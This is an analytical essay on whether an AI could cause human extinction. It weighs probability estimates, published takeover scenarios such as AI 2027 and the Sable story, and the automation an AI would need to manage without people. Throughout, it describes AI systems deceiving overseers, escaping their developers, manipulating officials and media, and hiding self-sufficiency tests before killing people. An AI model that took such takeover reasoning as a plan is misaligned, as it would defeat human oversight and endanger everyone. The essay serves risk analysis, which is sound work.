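Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four requirements has a 30 per cent chance of being met. If the requirements are independent, so that meeting one makes the others no more or less likely, the chance of meeting all four is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8 per cent. If instead they all depend on a single capability, so that an AI meets either all of them or none, the chance of meeting all four rises to 30 per cent, although no individual estimate has changed. It cannot go higher, because all four cannot be met more often than any one of them.

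*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on how far to trust AI systems that work in several steps, makes the same point with a coin toss. If two steps both succeed whenever the same fair coin lands heads, each has a one-in-two chance and so does the pair, but multiplying their chances gives one in four. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, they can never both succeed, yet multiplying still gives one in four.

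The correct method is to estimate how likely each requirement is once the earlier ones have been met, then multiply the estimates. In the example, the first might have a 30 per cent chance, and each of the others a 70 per cent chance given those before it. The result is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 10 per cent. It depends heavily on the second, third and fourth numbers, which are hard to estimate because they apply to a world that does not exist yet.

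RAND's requirements seem to depend on one another in ways that could raise or lower the chance of an AI meeting them all. Better robots would help an AI to act physically, reduce its need for human helpers and partly replace maintenance crews, but they would not give it the objective of killing everyone. If that objective is independent and the other three requirements arrive together, the illustrative joint probability is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. It could also be lower. Taking over factories might make it harder for an AI to avoid notice, and people who had seen one robot hijacking would guard against the next.

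Forecasters have faced this problem when making real estimates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimated the chance of economically transformative AI arriving, not of extinction. It multiplied the probabilities of a series of conditions and reached 0.4 per cent, which was lower than its authors' own intuition. It advised readers who considered some conditions highly correlated to keep the estimate for the least likely of that group and set the rest to 100 per cent. That is sensible, but readers must still decide which conditions belong together, and this can matter more than any single estimate.

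Joseph Carlsmith also assigned probabilities to a chain of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10 per cent. He warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case splitting an argument into more steps lowers the final estimate. Dividing RAND's four requirements into eight could therefore make extinction look far less likely without any new evidence about AI.

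Carlsmith adds that a conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false, because there may be other routes to it. Geoengineering may be one, if it does not require the AI to outlast its maintainers. Sienicki and Sienicki reject using a single multiplication for all scenarios, partly because different factors matter on different routes. They ask for separate evidence at each step, including evidence that people would fail to intervene and that survivors would fail to adapt. RAND's list is more useful for examining these steps than for producing a percentage. If a requirement is necessary for a route, preventing it blocks that route, however likely the other routes are.

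### The reply that control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND measured the wrong thing. It argues that those who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength and disable enough of the opposition that the rest give up. An AI could take power the same way and then kill people with no time limit.

The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. By its figures, the bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, after which all 9 million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered. The same proportion of today's world population would be roughly a million people, a tiny fraction of the deaths RAND's scenarios require.

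A reader objected in a comment on the article that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone, and that RAND had deliberately considered only methods that might cause extinction. The Observatory's author replied that in historical genocides, control had made the killing easy.

Both have a point. RAND's calculations about warheads and survivors hold regardless of who is in charge. But they assume people are free to flee, hide and organise, and a ruler who had disarmed the population and controlled its food could take that freedom away. RAND has studied loss of control elsewhere, in Somani, Friedman and colleagues' *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). The extinction report would have been stronger if it had considered what an AI could do to a population it already governed.

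### Would people surrender to an AI?

The Rotterdam comparison leaves out much of what made the surrender possible. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, so the figure omits the soldiers who had already died. The Germans also had an army in the country and enough aircraft to bomb other cities. Few further deaths were needed because millions of willing soldiers and workers had already given the attacker overwhelming force. An AI would have to acquire comparable means before it could make such a threat. RAND's requirements for physical control and human help would therefore apply to the takeover as well as the killing.

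The proportion also varies. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the same war, over a tenth of its population, and did not surrender. Whether people surrender depends a good deal on what they expect to happen afterwards. Most Dutch people could reasonably expect to survive an occupation, and surrendering stopped the bombing. People would have little reason to surrender to an enemy they knew wanted everyone dead. An AI could get around this by hiding its aim or by promising to spare those who obeyed. The Observatory expects it to manipulate the news and social media to weaken resistance. That may be plausible, but it is the same deception that RAND says an AI would need.

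The Dutch surrender also did not give Germany irreversible control. The Dutch government had escaped to London, other countries went on fighting, and the occupation ended after five years. A takeover would have to succeed everywhere, or at least leave no rival able to undo it. Scaling up the death toll from one small country does little to show how hard that would be.

The occupation does support the Observatory in one respect, because control made mass killing easier. The Germans murdered more than 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, nearly all of them after the surrender and with help from Dutch officials, police and railway staff. But most of the officials who helped were not targets themselves, and a campaign to kill everyone would eventually have to target them too.

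### Slow killing still needs a workforce

Once an AI had secured control, it would not need to be self-sufficient right away. People could go on running the power stations and repairing the data centres for as long as it wanted them to. This is the best part of the Observatory's reply, because the AI would no longer have to kill the last humans before the last generator failed, as it would in RAND's scenarios. Nor would it have to meet all four requirements at the same time. An AI might even take control with no plan to kill anyone and adopt one later.

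The AI would still need the objective of causing extinction at some point. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future but people might live in material comfort. If people could no longer threaten the AI, it might have no reason to kill them, and it would have a practical reason to keep alive those who did its repairs.

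The AI could therefore postpone the logistics requirement but not avoid it. Before the last technicians died, machines would have to do everything the technicians did, including making more machines. Human workers would have to build much of the industry this requires, under threat or without understanding its purpose, possibly for decades. The Observatory's author says the AI would have billions of years, which assumes its control never fails. If people had a 10 per cent chance of regaining control in each decade (another invented figure), the AI would have about a 35 per cent chance of keeping control for a century.

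To avoid the mistake Capek's robots made, an AI would have to test whether its industry could run without people before killing them. A meaningful test would require sending the human workers home long enough for spare parts to run out, which might well make them suspicious.

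## How do published AI-risk scenarios get from software to mass death?

In most published scenarios, people hand their work to machines for ordinary reasons, such as profit or fear of a rival. This would arouse less suspicion of the AI. By the time the last people die, robots already run the mines and factories. The scenarios tend to describe at length how the software escapes control, but cover the robots in a few paragraphs.

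### Five stories sorted by intent

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy for people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask "But how?" Their decision tree sorts scenarios by who, if anyone, intended the killing, and puts each into the first category it fits. A scenario still counts as intentional if a plan to kill only some people ends up killing nearly everyone.

The tree covers every possible omnicide because it has a branch for every possible answer about intent, but that doesn't make any branch likely or even feasible. Critch and Tsimerman tell one story for each branch. They present the stories as possibilities that people can work to avoid, not as forecasts.

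| Who intends the killing | When robots replace workers and soldiers | How people die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | By about 2030, when robots do almost all paid work | Machines take over the farmland and people starve |
| States | Before the war, when industry automates and drones replace soldiers | Automated retaliation grows into a global war |
| Institutions | By 2029, when company robots mine and build enough to make more robots | A company releases an engineered disease after a government attacks another company |
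| Individuals | No such step | A small group launches attacks it has rehearsed in simulations |
| An AI | After a world war between people, before the final killing | Many die in the war; machines later use the rest as raw material |

Robots replace workers or soldiers in four of the five stories. In the story about states, cheap robots make countries less dependent on trade, so their leaders come to see one another as expendable. They program drone fleets to retaliate whenever a rival crosses a certain line, and each retaliation triggers another. The machines go on fighting as people die out. The start of this war is easier to believe than most because no machine has to rebel or want anything. The end is harder to believe because Critch and Tsimerman describe mining and manufacturing only as "more automated", not fully automated, and a global war would destroy many of the factories that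 kept the drones flying.

The story about individuals is the weakest. In it, a group that wants everyone dead practises in a simulated world until it has solved every problem, then carries out the plan. But a simulation can reveal only the problems its designers thought to include. The story also doesn't explain how a few people could reach survivors all over the world without a robot workforce.

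People do much more, including much of the killing, in the one story where the final intention is an AI's than they do in the others. Society forbids general-purpose AI systems to act on anyone who has not consented, so companies run by AI employ people to carry out the AI's instructions. Many of these employees know that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it. Later, two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humanity accepts them as its government, fights everyone else, and wins with the systems' help. The AI systems build an economy that needs no people only after the war.

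### When the killing comes

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the killing starts only after machines can do everything. The scenario has two endings, and humanity dies in the one called "race". In 2027, researchers at a fictional American company find signs that their best AI is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The AI then designs a successor that serves its own interests, and by 2028 senior officials in Washington rely on that successor's advice.

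In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the United States and China open special economic zones where AI plans the factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries replace their rival AI systems with a jointly designed one. The rival systems have arranged this deal for their own benefit, but people take it for a peace agreement. In mid-2030, the new AI kills most of humanity with an engineered disease, and drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines.

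Because the AI meets all four of RAND's requirements before anyone dies, this order of events deals with the objection that a campaign to kill everyone would destroy its own suppliers. But it requires industry to grow extraordinarily fast. The scenario suggests that a robot economy could double in about a year, partly because a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less time than that. The speed at which a factory makes cars is poor evidence of how quickly factories could make more factories, because a car factory does not make its own presses, computer chips or power stations.

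In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute start the killing much earlier. The middle part of the book follows Sable, an AI that copies itself out of the company that trained it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable worries about competing AI systems while it still needs people to run its infrastructure. It spreads an engineered disease that weakens human control and leaves the victims dependent on Sable for treatment. Six months later, a tenth of humanity is dead. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead.

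In this story, the killing causes the automation. Sable needs enough deaths to make people accept robots, but few enough that the power stations keep running. The range between those limits might be narrow. Ports, electricity grids and chip factories would have to keep operating after losing a tenth of their staff, while more people were still dying. An AI would have no precedent for how many deaths its suppliers could withstand.

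Sable still depends on a shrinking human population, which works beside the humanoid robots. It becomes independent three years after its escape, when it learns to redesign itself and develops self-copying molecular machines in about a week. Everyone left then dies, perhaps because Sable kills them, or perhaps because its power plants boil the oceans. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people "tend to die as a side effect" when an indifferent AI uses the world's resources for its own ends.

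The molecular machines therefore replace the whole supply chain. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the ending as their best guess at what is physically possible. That may be a reasonable guess about the limits of technology, but it does little to support the timing, because a physically possible technology could take a week or a century to develop.

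In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He argues that they could do this without being much cleverer than people, if there were enough of them and they worked together. He sets no date for any killing.

Karnofsky bases his estimate of the number of AI copies on the computing needed to train the first human-level system, which he takes to be 10³⁰ operations. He assumes that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the same amount of computing could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use it to run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there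 would be 30 million. Karnofsky notes that the report he draws on gives a higher total if one uses all of its central assumptions.

This calculation is useful because it doesn't depend on superintelligence, but it leaves out physical work. Three hundred million remote workers could design many factories but couldn't physically build one. Karnofsky expects AI systems to gain physical power as businesses and armies connect them to robots and weapons, or as they acquire property where they can build equipment. They would attack once they had enough power to overpower everyone else. They might still need people then, since enslaving or containing humanity would count as defeating it.

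### Who builds the first machines

People build the first machines in all three accounts. In *AI 2027*, workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the special economic zones for very high salaries. The AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, including on the details of factory construction. This is a sensible way around the shortage of robots, because people can do the work before robots are good enough. Governments and investors fund the construction because they expect to get rich or fear falling behind.

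Sable's helpers are more mixed. It earns money as a remote freelancer, befriends lonely people and bribes researchers. The Spectator's review also describes cults that happily serve Sable, and a remote barn that Sable equips with money from someone it manipulated through gambling wins. Later, people build the humanoid robots because so many of their colleagues have died. They also devote all the world's AI chips to running copies of Sable, believing this will help cure the disease.

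Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. They might also build robots that AI systems could later take control of, without knowing that this could happen. Others might knowingly help an AI because it threatened them or honestly promised to treat them better once it was in charge. They could rent servers and buy land on its behalf, and because the property would officially belong to a person, the authorities might not notice anything wrong.

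The people who build these machines don't have to want anyone dead. They believe they are earning a living, defending their country or curing the sick, and they cannot refuse to take part in a killing they don't know about. If a scenario has a general order a massacre, each soldier who receives the order could disobey. A scenario that relies on ignorance removes most of those chances to refuse, but people must stay ignorant until they can no longer stop the AI.

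The AI's deception doesn't last in *AI 2027*. Worried researchers write a memo, somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*, and foreign leaders demand a pause. A committee votes to let the company carry on anyway, though two changed votes would have reversed the decision. By this point the scenario depends on well-informed people making a bad decision under pressure, which doesn't require the AI to be unusually good at deception. The scenario's other ending, in which humans remain in control, begins with the decision to slow down.

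The authors say the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems right for the committee, which already wants to continue. It is much less convincing for what the AI systems do later. A typical lobbyist could not persuade two hostile armed forces to take people out of the loop, or then get both governments to accept a single replacement under international monitoring.

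### Whether a story counts as evidence

Critics object that these scenarios offer vivid detail in place of evidence. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that *AI 2027* rests almost entirely on its narrative, because the forecasting models behind it are faulty, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's book has only narratives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also complain that the book lacks the evidence its title promises. They have an interest in the dispute, since they are told that their company's work will destroy the world, but that does not answer their complaint.

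The critics are right that detail can mislead. Each new detail makes a story easier to imagine but also gives it another way to be wrong. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. A reader might find every step plausible, but the chance of all ten happening is only about 11 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that the Sable story isn't a prediction and that any particular path soon becomes very unlikely. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose a slow, comprehensible version because a faster one would have felt less plausible. They selected the story partly for its plausibility, so readers should not treat that plausibility as evidence.

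They defend the conclusion on other grounds. According to SuperSummary, they compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person, who can predict losing without being able to predict the program's moves. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they add that their case rests on the general arguments in the first part of the book, and that almost all paths lead to the same outcome.

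The defenders are right that refuting one step doesn't refute the conclusion. If Sable could not bribe one researcher, it might bribe another or find a way to do without one. But people can be confident that Stockfish will win because it has played a great many games under fixed rules, with the same pieces as its opponent. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. It would control almost nothing at the start, since people own the factories and weapons, and even a better player can lose if the handicap is large enough.

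The argument from many routes also depends on how much the routes have in common. If five independent routes each had an 11 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 44 per cent. But if every route required the same step, and that step had only a 20 per cent chance of success, adding more routes could never raise the total above 20 per cent.

Many of the software steps in these stories do look replaceable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a video retelling gave Sable abilities closer to those of existing AI, such as reasoning in ordinary language and running as many separate copies. The plot still works with these changes, which supports the scenarios' defenders. But almost all the listed changes concern how the software thinks and learns. Most of these scenarios still need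 machines that can do without people, whatever the software is like.

A sufficiently capable AI might find a way around that step too, and Sable's molecular machines are an attempt to describe one. But a defender's claim that it would find one is a claim about chemistry and manufacturing. It needs its own evidence, because people's failure to think of every route does not show that a route exists.

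Neither side can settle the matter by counting stories. A sceptic might list a hundred possible futures, find that AI kills everyone in only one of them, and conclude that the risk is 1 per cent. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that the futures on such a list are not equally specific or equally likely. He is right, but this also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares when they suggest that ten or a hundred stories of ruin would be even more convincing than one, because a writer could also produce a hundred stories of survival.

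Breaking an argument into steps does not always make disaster look unlikely, though sceptics sometimes assume it does. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses an argument in which humanity survives if AI stops improving, if society stops developing it, if its goals turn out to be safe, or if people can catch and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four protections to fail. Its probability is about 6 per cent if each protection has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, and about 66 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance.

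The number of steps therefore matters less than what one knows about each of them. The four protections also leave out the possibility that an AI wants people dead and escapes their oversight, but cannot run a power station without them. This could perhaps count as a limit on the AI's improvement, but someone estimating the odds might easily forget to include it.

The best reason to write a detailed scenario is that other people can then check it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tested the ideas in *AI 2027* in about 25 tabletop exercises, and they argue that the project would have lost much of its value if it had claimed only that a clever AI would find some way to win. They call their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than what follows, and they admit in a summary of the scenario that "much of this is guesswork". In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their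 most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

It is therefore too harsh to call all of *AI 2027* unfalsifiable. The part set after mid-2030 can't be checked, because nobody would be alive to do so. But the factories come earlier, and anyone can check whether the world is making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or by whatever later date the authors now expect.

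## Could supply, repair and production run without people?

How much automation a mass killing scenario needs depends on whether society is still functioning when the killing happens. While most people are alive and at work, machines have to replace only those who can't or won't take part, but once everyone is dead, machines have to do every job. Making a million robots a month would not prove that AI could manage without people, because people might still be mining the metal and repairing the machines.

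### Supplying a campaign while society still works

Some of the best recent figures on automated military supply come from Ukraine, where ground robots carry food and ammunition to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. The robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). A battalion commander later said robots handled about 80 per cent of one army corps' frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*. The defence minister wants robots to handle all frontline logistics.

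But trucks bring supplies most of the way to the front, and robots cover only the last few miles, where many of the robots are lost (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). People are still close behind. Ukrainian officers claim that in late 2025 a single remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days. No soldiers were at the position, but somebody had to maintain and reload the robot every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*).

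Using robots also adds to the work of factories. Ukraine ordered 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026 and wants to produce 50,000 by the end of the year, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026). The Israeli outlet Srugim reported in 2026 that Ukraine would need 150,000 to 200,000 a year for robots to take over most frontline supply tasks. This year's target is a quarter to a third of that number. Either the corps with the 80 per cent figure is well ahead of the others, or the two estimates count different things.

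Ukraine needs robots to carry ammunition because Russian drones make the roads near the front deadly. Mass killers seldom face that danger. People sheltering in a dormitory, like those the RSF killed in El Fasher, can't attack the lorries that supply their killers. A government might still want such robots so that fewer drivers would witness a massacre, but it would need people to move the ammunition for the rest of the journey.

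Factories have used robots for much longer than armies have. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that today a simple robot usually does 90 per cent of a task, and a person puts the box of parts next to it so that it doesn't have to walk.

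Without people, even a factory whose robots do 90 per cent of the work would probably stop as soon as the first box was empty. Lee's opponent in the debate, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, makes a similar point about whole economies in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Farmers with combine harvesters produce far more than medieval peasants did, but if nobody could do any farm work, the harvesters would stand still and people would starve. She argues that removing all the people from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero.

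Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation in a sector. At "adequacy", machines could keep the sector going without people, however badly. At "parity", losing the machines would slow it more than losing the people. At "supremacy", it would do better with no people in it, as is already true of computer chess. She thinks AI research may be close to adequacy. She expects the production of AI systems, which includes chip factories and power stations, to reach it later, because AI would first have to learn physical skills and have enough machines to use them.

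A government that means to kill part of a population doesn't need to automate any sector fully, because it can leave the last 10 per cent of each task to people it does not intend to kill.

### If everyone died at once

In 2022, Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts replies that an AI that caused this in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. People run the power plants that supply its electricity and make the spare parts those plants need. The most advanced chips come from a chain of specialised companies around the world, and only a few companies can do each step. Their engineers learned much of what they know by working beside more experienced colleagues, and nobody has written it all down.

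AI Impacts puts the lifetime of AI chips at about five to seven years. If every chip lasted exactly six years and their ages were evenly spread when production stopped, a sixth of the original stock would fail each year, and none would be left after six years.

A real stock of chips would fail less evenly than this. If AI companies had doubled their purchases every year, about half of their working chips would be less than a year old when production stopped, and half of the stock would fail in about five years instead of three. Some chips would outlast the average, and an AI could keep others switched off as spares.

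An AI that lost half its chips could run fewer copies of itself, or smaller and more efficient ones, so it would not become half as clever. Even if the number of copies fell in proportion to the chips, half of Karnofsky's 300 million would still be running after three years, and 25 million after five and a half. That would be plenty of engineers, provided they had robots and electricity. Chip failures would therefore do little to limit what an AI could do in the first few years, though it would eventually have to make new chips. The electricity would probably fail much sooner than the chips, since most power stations can't run for long without fuel deliveries and repairs.

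AI Impacts accepts that an AI might work out how to do all this by itself. But killing everyone before it had tested its skills would put its own future at risk, and people would notice the tests. An AI running its own chip factory would be much easier to detect than one lying about its aims.

Such tests might be more welcome than this implies. A company selling data centres maintained entirely by robots would have plenty of customers, and its competitors would hurry to catch up. An AI could therefore practise most of the skills it needed in public, on equipment that people had paid for. Only the last test, running everything without human workers, would be hard to explain.

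A reader who commented on AI Impacts' post had a different complaint, that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. One possible solution is to use the things people leave behind when they die.

### Could an AI live on salvage?

If everyone died at once, they would leave behind an enormous number of chips, vehicles and solar panels. Suppose an AI as capable as a brilliant human engineer survives on one computer, with one solar panel and two robots under its control. The robots find more chips and panels, which let the AI run more copies of itself, and they build more robots from scrap, which help with the finding and building.

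A grid collapse would not stop this AI. Many rooftop solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a competent electrician or a robot with the right skills could rewire them to work without it. Rooftop panels can last 25 to 30 years or more, so an AI running on them would have power for decades, though far less than a modern data centre uses.

The robots are a bigger problem. A robot built by another robot from car parts would probably be clumsier and less reliable than the original, which would be wearing out in the meantime. The number of robots grows only if each one builds, on average, more than one working successor before it breaks. Suppose 1,000 robots are left and each lasts a year. If each builds 1.2 successors, there will be about 6,200 robots after ten years, but if each builds 0.8, there will be about 110. Nobody knows whether the real figure would be above or below 1, because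 nobody has built robots that can reproduce from scrap.

Salvaged chips would also have to last until the robots could make new ones. Human manufacturers choose methods that are cheap at enormous scale. An AI might accept slower, more expensive methods that need simpler equipment, so it might not have to rebuild today's supply chain exactly. But even a simple chip factory needs pure materials and precise tools, which robots made of car parts might not be able to produce. The number of chips needed to control each robot also matters a lot. If each robot needed thousands of the best ones, the AI could run out long before it had a useful workforce.

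An AI with good robots and modest computing needs might therefore survive on salvage after killing everyone. AI Impacts is still right to call this a gamble, at least for an AI that could safely wait.

### Does it take molecular machines?

Sable's story depends on self-copying molecular machines, which may be impossible or decades away. A scenario does not need them if it includes an ordinary robot industry. An AI that had gained control of one country, perhaps through leaders who relied on its advice, could have robots built there that then build more robots. Some would probably be humanoid so that they could operate machines designed for people. The AI would turn against humanity only when this industry no longer needed human workers.

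This version requires no new physics, but it is slower and far more visible. The industry would need its own mines, power stations and chip factories, and enough of them to survive retaliation. Other countries could see it growing and bomb it before it was finished, but they might not want to, because bombing a rival's industry on suspicion could start a war. Robot factories look much the same whether they are meant to export cars or to replace humanity.

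An AI that did not rely on molecular machines would therefore need either to keep its factories secret or to have people welcome them. Industry on that scale would be very hard to hide, so it seems more plausible that people would welcome the factories, as they do in *AI 2027*.

### When could AI manage without people?

Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term people use in too many ways. She defines it as AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair buildings and power lines, mine quartz for new chips, and cope with any pollution they caused.

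The definition depends on what people have built, so an AI with all the necessary skills would not count if people still maintained its power stations. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between skills and infrastructure to last more than a couple of years, because companies would be racing to automate their own production.

She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee disagrees strongly in the Asterisk debate.

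| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of self-sufficient AI | More than 50 per cent within 10 years | Less than 10 per cent within 20 years |
| Median estimate | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Main obstacle for robots | Their control software | Their hands, durability and cost of repair |
| Human helpers AI might still need near the end | Perhaps only thousands | Far more, possibly tens of millions |

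Lee also gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He has written about robots for years and has learned to expect delays. Six years before the debate, he watched small robots deliver lunch to students at George Mason University and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but they still aren't everywhere. Self-driving cars also took longer than he expected. About ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

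Robots' hands are one point of dispute. Lee doubts that any current humanoid robot comes near the human hand's sense of touch or range of movement. Cotra suspects that the robots' main problem is poor control. Binder's essay supports her by showing how much a skilled person can do with a poor hand. Amputees have farmed and welded with a two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch, and people have performed surgery with remote-controlled arms.

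Lee's point about durability is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, and cuts on its fingers heal. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week, a person currently has to replace it. Better software would help the robot diagnose the fault, but it would still need a new motor.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI to do those workers' jobs because it is profitable. If they haven't, she says, a very capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her second reply is weaker if the AI has little time to make mistakes, and it would have about six years if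 people were dead and its chips were failing.

Forecasters can at least estimate the number of robots. Cotra says that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots are coming out of factories, and she suggests extrapolating the growth in production once people agree the robots are good enough. Lee has in mind between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable robots. If factories make 10,000 this year and double their output every year, the total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, even if none break. If output triples every year instead, the total reaches 100 million after about nine years.

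If AI relies on robots, Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore requires either production that grows much faster than doubling or an AI that can manage with fewer robots than Lee assumes. She expects very rapid progress in AI, which might make either possible, and she also doesn't rule out the use of tiny, partly biological machines instead. Lee's examples show convincingly that robots spread slowly when a person can cheaply do the awkward part of the job. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if AI could design the factories and supervise the workers itself.

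Both think AI will be able to operate with fewer people well before it can operate with none. Lee imagines people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do, and says this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubts that a few thousand helpers would be enough, because the jobs are spread across so many places. For example, if an AI needs ore from a particular mine in Chile and robots can do only 99 per cent of the work there, someone has to be at the mine to do the rest.

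Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to work out who these people are and track how their number changes. This would be more useful for judging takeover scenarios than another forecast of when the number will reach zero. An AI that needs 50 million people must keep much of an economy running, whereas one that needs 1,000 might be able to rely on threats or volunteers.

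### How fast could robots build robots?

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do any work that people can, at a competitive cost. He admits that current systems are not close to this, and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. He asks how quickly an economy could grow if robots did all the physical work.

His data come from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. Together, the tables make it possible to calculate how fast the whole system could expand if it used its output to make more of itself.

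As a simplified example, suppose that machinery worth $10 million can make another $7 million worth of machinery a year, after replacing everything that wears out, and that the new machinery starts work immediately. The stock then grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year, so it doubles in about a year (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by 0.7).

Binder gets about the same answer for the real economy. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for the time it takes to build things. If people consumed half of what the economy made, output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Binder expects robots to remove that limit cheaply. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks running day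 and night.

A later part of his series, *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, allows producers to change their methods to suit robots. This raises the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

These estimates are better evidence than the car-factory comparison in *AI 2027*, because the tables include a factory's suppliers. But they describe an economy that is already fully automated. Binder expects the first doubling of total output from today's economy to take several years, because there are hardly any autonomous robots yet and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

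*AI industrial takeoff part 1* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. The disagreement is mainly about what AI will be able to do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review economic models of full automation and also find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines. Binder discussed his work with the research organisation Forethought in Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). A forum user who reposted the interview commented that Binder shows such an explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, and most of the uncertainty comes from Binder's assumption about AI.

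For mass killing scenarios, Binder's treatment of tasks that are hard to automate matters more than the exact doubling time. If people still had to do one task in 20, he calculates, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whom robots had replaced could move to the remaining tasks. He reasonably concludes that a few such tasks would hardly slow the boom. But the economy could grow explosively for years while still depending on people to do them. If an AI killed everyone during that time, production would stop unless the AI could quickly learn to do those tasks itself.

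The slow start also counts against killing first and building later. Binder's first doubling takes several years even with billions of people available to help and nobody attacking the factories. In the even-aged example, an AI that had just killed everyone would lose half its chips in three years. It would have to build a new chip industry in that time or soon after, with the robots it already had.

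### Who doesn't need self-sufficient AI?

An AI that doesn't care whether it survives can ignore much of this. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might do something like a murder-suicide, but argues that this is less likely, because an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources and kill everyone in the process. That is plausible if the AI chooses its own aims, but the argument doesn't apply if a person who wants everyone dead, and who might not mind dying either, gives the AI that aim.

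But even a suicidal campaign needs supplies until it is over. An actor that doesn't mind dying avoids the problem completely only if its method needs no follow-up, which may be true of RAND's geoengineering scenario.

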